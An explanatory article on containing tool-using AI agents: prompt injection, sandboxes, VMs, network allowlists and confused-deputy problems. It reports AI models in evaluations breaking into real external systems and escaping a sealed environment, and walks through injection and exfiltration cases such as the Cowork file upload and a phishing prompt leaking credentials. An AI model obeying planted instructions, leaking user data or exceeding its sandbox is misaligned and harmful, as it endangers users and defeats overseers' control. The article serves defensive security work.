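# Containers and sandboxed checks as a defence for tool-using AI agents, and why task-dependent checks are hard to specify

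## How tool-using agents work and how attackers steer them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a person's request by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like fetch email, make a bank transfer or save a file. People use agents to sort their inboxes, book travel and write code, and these tasks require the agents to read a lot of text from strangers. An attacker can plant a sentence in an email or on a web page that steers an agent into an action its user never asked for, and no developer has yet trained a model that resists this every time.

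Some defences are designed to limit what an agent can do when an attacker has fooled its model. Engineers can run the agent inside a container, which cuts it off from most files and network addresses. They can also put a reference monitor, a separate component that checks every action against a rule, between the agent and its tools. Both techniques come from ordinary computer security, where most programs have one known job. But an agent's job changes with each request, so the most important check, whether an action serves that request, is hard to specify in advance.

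### The agent loop

An assistant might have tools to read and send email, list bank transactions, send money and edit files. Its user might type "refund the person who sent me money last week". The model cannot access the bank account directly, because it only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, passes it text and executes its tool calls.

The harness first sends the model the request and a description of each tool. The model outputs a tool call, which names one function and gives its arguments. In this case, it calls list_transactions for the past week. The harness runs that function, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The text now includes a payment of 40 euros from Ana, and the model next outputs send_money(Ana, 40). The harness makes the transfer, appends the bank's confirmation and calls the model once more. This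 time the model outputs a closing message to the user, and the loop ends. The sequence of calls and results is the agent's trajectory for that task.

Nobody writes an agent's trajectory down beforehand. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a security engineer normally has a program to analyse and a developer who knows what it is for. With an agent, the engineer has only a sentence from the user, and the agent in effect composes a new program for each one.

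The refund request is adapted from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for checking agents' actions. The paper pairs it with a second request to the same kind of assistant, "summarize my inbox". Suppose one email in the inbox is from an attacker and contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The assistant has to read that email to summarize it. If it then pays that account by calling send_money, the same tool that the refund needs, the transfer is an induced action, meaning an action that the request didn't call for and that the agent took because an attacker steered it.

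### Prompt injection

The attacker's email is a prompt injection, text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent do what the attacker wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides such attacks by where the text enters. In a direct injection, a malicious user types it into the prompt. In an indirect injection, it arrives through an outside source the model consults for the task, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be an innocent victim. This is the kind that threatens the assistant with the inbox. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. Some researchers do without the distinction between direct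 and indirect injection, including Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025).

Such emails already circulate. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs tested an agent called Manus and used one email to run their own code in its environment. Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. The flaw has since been patched. In a consumer survey by the firm Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of respondents had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

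### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. When a site pasted a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor could slip in a command of their own. Web developers fixed this with the parameterized query, in which the programmer sets the structure of the command first and the database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C says more bluntly that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, only a next token (a word or piece of a word)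 to predict from all the text so far.

Developers use markers to show which text came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to obey the user's text and use the tool's only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of where text came from follows these markers. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled text written by real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being user text, which showed that the writing style had outweighed the label.

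This confusion also affects what agents do. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command was furthest from user text in the model's activations, and 70% of the time when it was closest. The models they probed were mid-sized, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest ones.

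There is also a mathematical argument that some confusion must remain. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could guess, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both origins are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability

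½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. At the model's input the overlap is certain, since words like "write" and "help" occur in instructions and data alike and the model converts each to the same vector either way. Deeper in the network, where context has changed the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. The classifier experiments are decent evidence that the assumption holds in practice.

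Their proof then adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. They conclude that no mechanism working wholly inside this computation can guarantee perfect protection. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed, which could be very rarely. It also does not apply where something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

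Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, because the agent has to act on the data it reads. The recipient and amount of the refund come from the transaction list, so whoever can alter that list can alter the payment without giving the agent any instructions. Some instructions found in data are also useful. An agent summarizing a software bug report may see that the bug depends on another one and sensibly summarize both. Tool documentation also comes from outside, and it is supposed to change what the agent does.

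### Changing what the model tends to do, and limiting what it can do

The defences fall into two groups. The first aims to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. Developers train it to ignore them, word its standing instructions more carefully, or mark untrusted passages more clearly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these approaches, along with filters that scan text for attacks, as heuristic, meaning that they help but guarantee nothing. The second group limits what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. If the harness withholds send_money while the assistant summarizes the inbox, no email can make the assistant use that tool to move money. Another option is to ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, though tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones.

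Training has made agents considerably harder to steer. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. That rate is low, but real attackers could easily make more than 15 attempts, since each may require only sending an email.

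Older figures show that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

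Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a checker is right 99% of the time, an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations resist every variant an attacker tries, but more attempts still improve the attacker's overall odds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, describes broad agreement among researchers that the problem can in practice be contained but not solved.

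### The hijacked-agent assumption

Engineers who want a limit to hold regardless of the model therefore design for the worst case, in which an attacker has hijacked the agent and chooses every tool call the model proposes. David C likewise advises anyone building such a system to work out the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. With the inbox assistant, the attacker could send email in the user's name, empty the account and rewrite files.

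Assuming that the agent is already hijacked is pessimistic for a model that resists most attacks, but there are good reasons to do it. Tiffany and colleagues note that the usual test, which plants injections and counts how many work, mixes up the strength of the outer defence with the model's own resistance. A weak rule can look excellent when it is tested around a model that resists most injections. Starting from a hijacked agent tests the rule alone, so the result still holds when a developer switches models or an attacker finds a better phrasing. This approach also covers harm without any attacker, since agents sometimes drift from a long task or improvise an unwanted workaround.

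The assumption is that the attacker controls the model, but not everything else. In Tiffany and colleagues' version, the request comes from the user, the tools do what their documentation describes, and no tool call can bypass the harness and its checks. The defence may fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold.

### How researchers measure a defence

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an environment built to test them. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and invented data such as emails, calendar entries and bank payments. Each workplace has a set of user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and a set of attacker goals. In the banking workplace, for instance, one user task is to pay a bill saved in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker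 can insert text at certain places in the data, such as the body of an email.

Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives the security cases, 629 of them in the first version:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
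| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later work uses more; Tiffany and colleagues count 949 pairs.

The two most important measures are utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. An agent that completes 80 of the 97 tasks has a utility of 82%, and if attackers reach their goal in 63 of the 629 cases, the attack success rate is 10%. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but completes no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues also measure utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

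An attack success rate is only as informative as the attacks used to measure it. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack and little else. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers can add attacks aimed at a specific defence, and they sometimes count a case as a success for the attacker if any one of several attacks works.

AgentDojo determines whether a task succeeded using a short program that a person wrote for that specific task. The program compares the simulated data before and after the run, checks the agent's answer and returns yes or no. A similar program for each attacker goal determines whether the attacker succeeded. Other test environments use a language model as the judge, which takes far less work, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

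These programs have an easier task than a defence does. The people who wrote them already knew the request, the contents of the inbox and the correct result, and the programs check the outcome only after the agent has finished. A check on a real assistant has to decide before the money leaves the account, for a request that its designers have never seen.

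## Isolation: containers, virtual machines and network limits

Isolation limits the harm a hijacked agent can do by limiting what it can reach. Before the agent starts, an engineer chooses which files, network addresses and credentials its programs can use, and software that the model doesn't control enforces that choice. Text that the model reads can't expand this access, because the model's output can't change the enforcing software. Isolation doesn't depend on detecting the attack or working out what the user wanted. However, a hijacked agent can still use the access it has in any way the attacker likes.

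*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word isolation more loosely, applying it to five boundaries, including the one between a user's text and the developer's instructions. That boundary depends partly on the model, so it can fail when an attacker fools the model. Containers and virtual machines don't rely on the model to enforce their boundaries.

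### From containers to virtual machines

A program opens a file or sends data over a network by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in what stands between the agent's programs and the kernel of the host (the real machine).

A Linux container relies on features of the host's kernel. Namespaces give a group of programs a private view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network connections. A program cannot open a file that is missing from this view. Control groups cap the memory and processor time that the group can use. A system-call filter blocks types of kernel request that the programs do not need to make.

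All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). The software that starts containers can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites one in a component that many agent sandboxes use. Before it was patched, it let a specially built container reach the host's files. In a benchmark that Rashidi describes, capable AI models found and exploited known types of flaw that researchers had deliberately built into containers.

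A process sandbox does a similar job for a single command. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux start the command with restrictions that every program it launches inherits. This inheritance is important for coding agents because they write and run their own scripts. A check inside the agent application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application can no longer monitor what happens once the command starts another program. Process sandboxes also start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that a container or small virtual machine can be excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. But the sandboxed command still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel bug is as dangerous here as in a container.

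gVisor adds a layer. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls itself, which leaves much less of the host's kernel exposed to attack. The extra step takes time. In *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 description of a system for healthcare agents, the measured delay was 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, and reading files in sequence carried an overhead of 20 to 40%. Neither made much difference to those agents, which waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model. Software that reads many files could suffer more, and some programming tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor doesn't reproduce perfectly.

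A virtual machine is the strongest of these mechanisms. A program called a hypervisor simulates hardware, on which a complete guest operating system runs with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines used to start slowly, but Firecracker, a minimal version designed for short jobs, boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends either gVisor or Kata Containers for agents that run code they have written. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine.

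### Files, network and credentials

Whichever mechanism engineers choose, they have to limit both file and network access, because each limit fails without the other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent that can connect to any address can send out any secrets it can read, such as the SSH keys developers use to log in to other machines. An agent without network access that can write to any file could alter something that runs outside the sandbox and regain network access that way.

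Engineers usually enforce the network limit with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all traffic must pass through. The proxy compares each requested domain with an allowlist. Podala Narasimha advises refusing every connection by default and allowing only the addresses the agent needs. Data can still leave through a domain on the list, so a shorter list is safer.

A sandbox can't stop an attacker who has copied a password or access token from using it on another computer. The safest arrangement is to keep such credentials out of the sandbox while still letting the agent use the accounts they open. The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this for git, which developers use to store and share code. The sandbox contains only a limited credential that works with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends code, the proxy checks this credential and the details of the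 request, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch of the project. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could still send bad code to that branch, but it could not steal the token.

### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares the isolation in three of the company's products. The comparison is useful because the same company chose a different mechanism for each product, even though the models were similar.

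| Product | Isolation | What a hijacked agent can reach | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The container, for one session | No access to the user's own files; nothing persists |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Can change the project folder and read most of the computer | The user must judge requests to go beyond the sandbox |
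| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user has shared | A full virtual machine must start; security software can't see inside |

The claude.ai container runs code for people using the chat website. None of that code touches the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions apart. OpenAI's Codex has used a similar arrangement. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents of that type run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files and its own network restrictions.

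Claude Code would be much less useful without access to the developer's files and command line. Anthropic at first protected users by asking them to approve every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a process sandbox in which commands can write to the project folder but have no network access by default. Most commands in the sandbox run without approval, and permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

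The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, describes several gaps in this boundary. By default, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer apart from certain blocked folders. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on the permission system. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox.

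By design, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can also ask to run it outside, and the user decides whether to allow it. An attacker who fools the model can therefore expand what the agent can reach if an inattentive user approves the request. Administrators can turn this option off, and the sandbox meets the strict definition of isolation only when they do.

Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge shell commands. Its virtual machine has a separate kernel, file system and list of processes. The only host folders it can access are the one the user selects and one containing Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and a shared folder can be read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if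 the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

Anthropic originally ran the entire agent inside this virtual machine, where no outside component could grant an exception. This was secure, but Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the limits still apply to all code the agent runs. But it also moved out the local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools. The virtual machine doesn't restrict these servers, so users and administrators have to decide which to trust.

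Running an agent in a virtual machine can limit the damage if the agent is hijacked, but it can also make the hijacking harder to notice. Many companies install security software on every computer to watch for suspicious behaviour. This software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears from the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

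### A phishing exercise

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that came through the user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

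Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text does little against this attack, because the instruction came from the user, whom the model should obey. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack. A network limit would have blocked the transfer regardless of its purpose, and a file limit could have kept the model from reading the credentials.

The protection would have depended on how the sandbox was configured, however. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so the file limit would have helped only if someone had blocked the folder containing the credentials. The network limit is on by default, but when a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it, and this user had just agreed to run the attacker's prompt. An administrator can have Claude Code block such connections without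 asking, which would have been more dependable.

### Controls that NVIDIA considers mandatory

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, recommends a stricter boundary for coding agents. It considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, trusted destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the project folder.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the project folder.

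The rule about configuration files exists because these files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent can escape the sandbox by editing one. NVIDIA therefore wants users to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edits.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded project included a configuration file, and Claude Code acted on its settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying that step until the user had answered. Even a perfect sandbox would have made no difference, because the attacker's code ran before the protection began.

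NVIDIA also recommends, but does not require, that engineers prevent the agent from reading files outside the project folder, keep secrets away from it and give the sandbox a separate kernel. If a user allows an exception, NVIDIA says they should approve it again each time, and calls it inadequate to approve an action once and let the agent repeat it. Claude Code offers both options. NVIDIA's advice draws on its team's experience of attacks, and NVIDIA publishes no success rates showing how much each control contributes.

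### Separating apps from each other

A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't protect its tools from each other. If an assistant has an email app and a cloud storage app, a malicious email may steer it into taking documents from storage. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving each app its own isolated process and its own copy of the language model. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which apps it needs and passes messages between them. An ordinary program with no language model handles the messages and rejects any that don't fit a fixed format. Before apps share data, the hub asks the user for permission, and it adds a warning if the exchange wasn't part of its plan.

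In one demonstration, two ride-hailing apps reported their fares, and one included an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's price. When both apps shared one model, the model followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the malicious app's copy of the model, so the competitor's fare stayed the same. Isolation also helped when there was no attacker. After a user told a medical app about heart surgery, the shared system passed this information to a travel app that had made a vague request for personal data, while IsolateGPT asked the user first.

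Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks on both systems, using GPT-4. In the shared system, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% (roughly 120 attacks) led to a permission request to the user, and each request carried a warning. The remaining risk depends on how users respond, which the experiment didn't measure. Anthropic's 93% approval rate is a reason for caution, although most of the requests behind that figure were presumably harmless and had no such warning.

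In ordinary use, IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the shared system, and the separation added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the queries.

But the hub still plans with a language model that reads the descriptions apps supply. *ACE* (2025), a paper proposing an alternative design, reports that a malicious description can manipulate the plan and so influence which apps the system may call, even though each app runs in its own process. Malicious output from an app can also disrupt later steps. Wu and colleagues' design does not try to prevent attacks that stay within a single app, such as an email that makes the email app misuse the mailbox.

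### When the boundary is not where people think it is

All these guarantees assume that the boundary is configured as its owners believe. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which that assumption was false. Anthropic was testing how well its models could attack computer systems by having them break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The models found real systems on the internet and broke into them.

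An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the open connection. The earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in July, when it searched old records after OpenAI reported an incident of its own. Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them.

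These agents were pursuing the task they had been given, and no attacker had hijacked them. Anthropic criticizes them for disregarding evidence that their targets were real, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The case for isolation is unusually strong here, because the models' judgment had failed and a closed network connection would have been enough. But the people responsible had believed for months that the connection was closed.

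Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. A monitor must also watch each test and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Such mistakes seem fairly common.

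Careful configuration would not have prevented OpenAI's incident. Its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A separate kernel or a second boundary gives some protection against unknown flaws, because the agent then has to find more than one. In Anthropic's products, the widely used hypervisors and system-call filters worked, but a proxy that Anthropic had built failed. This suggests that engineers should check the parts they have written themselves most carefully.

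Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four open-source personal assistants against five attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as collecting stored credentials or overwriting the agent's own code. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of the attacks. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four and let one through because of a minor error. This is good evidence that sandboxes work when engineers set them up correctly, though the test covered only a few direct attacks. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with rules about individual actions on the same benchmark, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes.

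### The inbox assistant in a sandbox

Suppose an engineer runs the assistant that reads email and makes refunds in a virtual machine that can connect only to the mail server and the bank. The harness keeps the credentials outside the virtual machine. If the attacker's email hijacks the assistant, the assistant still can't open the tax records elsewhere on the user's computer, connect to the attacker's server or copy the bank password. These protections don't depend on how cleverly the attacker wrote the email.

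But the assistant can still call send_money with the attacker's account as the recipient. The harness makes the transfer using the correct credentials, and to the bank it looks like any other payment. The virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the payment uses a tool the engineer deliberately made available.

Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They tried to make each of the four assistants send messages to people it had no reason to contact, and all four did, including NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. An assistant has to send messages to be useful, and none of the four had an effective limit on who could receive them.

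Podala Narasimha cites a common rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires three things together: untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate or change things outside the system. Removing any one of them greatly limits the damage. The inbox assistant needs all three for its ordinary work, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to a bank account and makes payments. The engineer could withhold send_money while the assistant summarizes the inbox, but would have to restore it for a refund, so the right boundary would depend on what the user had asked for. A boundary that stays the same for every request would always have to allow send_money.

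## Harm through permitted channels

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever channels its sandbox leaves open. Security researchers described this problem long before language models existed. Butler Lampson wrote in 1973 about programs that leak the data people give them, and Norm Hardy wrote in 1988 about programs that misuse their permissions on someone else's behalf.

### The confinement problem

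Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to someone else. An operating system can stop the service from reading anything the customer hasn't handed over, but the service may still pass the data it did receive to its owner. Lampson calls preventing this the confinement problem. A leak is harder to notice than a badly done job, because the job leaves wrong results as evidence and a leak usually leaves no sign.

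One of Lampson's examples is the bill for using a service. The service's owner needs a copy to charge the customer, so the service could encode some of the customer's data in it. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but removing it completely is much harder. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information. He also describes covert channels, which are not meant to carry information. For instance, the service could vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

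Forbidding the service to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considers this "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposes instead that the customer determine everything that goes into each channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down to a pace the customer specified. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage might instead limit how much data gets through.

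A hijacked agent resembles Lampson's service, except that it works for an attacker instead of the service's owner. Lampson's solution, letting the user determine what the program sends out, is hard to apply to an agent, because a user who determined the content of every email and payment would be doing the work the agent was supposed to do.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing records were in the same folder. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there.

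Hardy explains that checking file names wouldn't have fixed this, because a rule that protected the billing file would miss other sensitive files in the folder, and a rule that protected the whole folder would block people with a good reason to write there. The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the company, and it couldn't specify which it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would have to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and this customer would have had none for the billing file.

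The inbox assistant is in a similar position when it reads the attacker's email. The attacker can't use the user's bank account, but the assistant can, and the attacker can use the email to give it an account number.

Programmers can rewrite a compiler so that it always uses the right permission. But David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. He recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion. The assistant would then lose send_money whenever it read a stranger's email. This would stop the attack, but the assistant also couldn't pay a genuine bill that arrived by email.

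Researchers define Hardy's term in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to an agent that gives its own user something the user may not access, such as a list of everyone's salaries. Under this definition, the transfer to the attacker wouldn't count, because the user is allowed to make payments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers the transfer. The paper examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, three widely available toolkits for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the particular account or amount in a tool call is authorized.

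### How files left Cowork

Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can connect only to domains on an allowlist. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use its models, because Cowork needs it to run. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through that address.

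The attack began with a document that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic's domain. No step required the user's approval. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the network rule didn't check whose account received the data.

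Both of the older problems appear here. The files left through a legitimate channel, just as data could leak through the bill in Lampson's example, and the agent used its permission to read them on behalf of someone who had no such permission. Requiring a valid key for the receiving account would not have helped, because the attacker had supplied one.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers couldn't have applied this rule, because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program.

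Allowing a domain lets an agent use every function it can reach through that domain. Anthropic's allowlist included its API's address, which also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now considers each entry a grant of capability.

*Claude Pirate*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, had already described the flaw in October 2025, in an earlier Claude feature for running code. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which is essentially the rule Anthropic later adopted. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, but acknowledged within a week that this was a mistake.

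### Other allowlists with the same weakness

The programmer Simon Willison has collected several similar cases in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could copy private emails into a form. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

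Allowlists of commands can fail too. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. It did not ask before running ping, which tests network connections but could also be used to send data out.

Anthropic and the container company Docker both warn that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out, since anyone can put content there. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks traffic by site name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It therefore can't distinguish the user's project from an attacker's on the same site. An organization can install its own proxy to inspect the traffic, but someone then has to decide which requests to that site are acceptable.

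### Damage inside the workspace

A hijacked agent can do harm without sending anything. Suppose the user gives the inbox assistant a folder of unpaid invoices. The assistant could delete them, or replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's so that the user later pays the attacker.

Making the folder read-only would prevent both, but then the assistant couldn't save a summary there or correct a mistake in a file. Cowork's option to allow changes but not deletions would keep the invoices in the folder, though the assistant could still alter the account number. Sharing only the invoices needed for the current job limits the damage with little inconvenience, as long as the user knows in advance which ones are needed.

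Approval prompts offer less protection here than users may expect. In one of Claude Code's sandbox modes, commands can change project files even when the user's settings would normally require approval for file edits.

### Payments and messages

The assistant needs to reach the bank, but a narrower rule could restrict who receives the money. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a list of verified accounts that a human operator writes and the model can't change. A transfer to the attacker's account would fail no matter how persuasive the email was.

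This rule would block very little legitimate work for a business that always pays the same suppliers. But the inbox assistant may need to refund Ana, who first paid the user last week and isn't on the list. The user could add her by hand, which is safe but makes the assistant less convenient. The list also doesn't stop an attacker from making the assistant pay a genuine supplier twice.

Restricting email to known contacts has a similar drawback, because the assistant couldn't answer a new customer. Emailing a permitted recipient can also be unsafe. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message could send data to an attacker.

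### Leaks through timing and order

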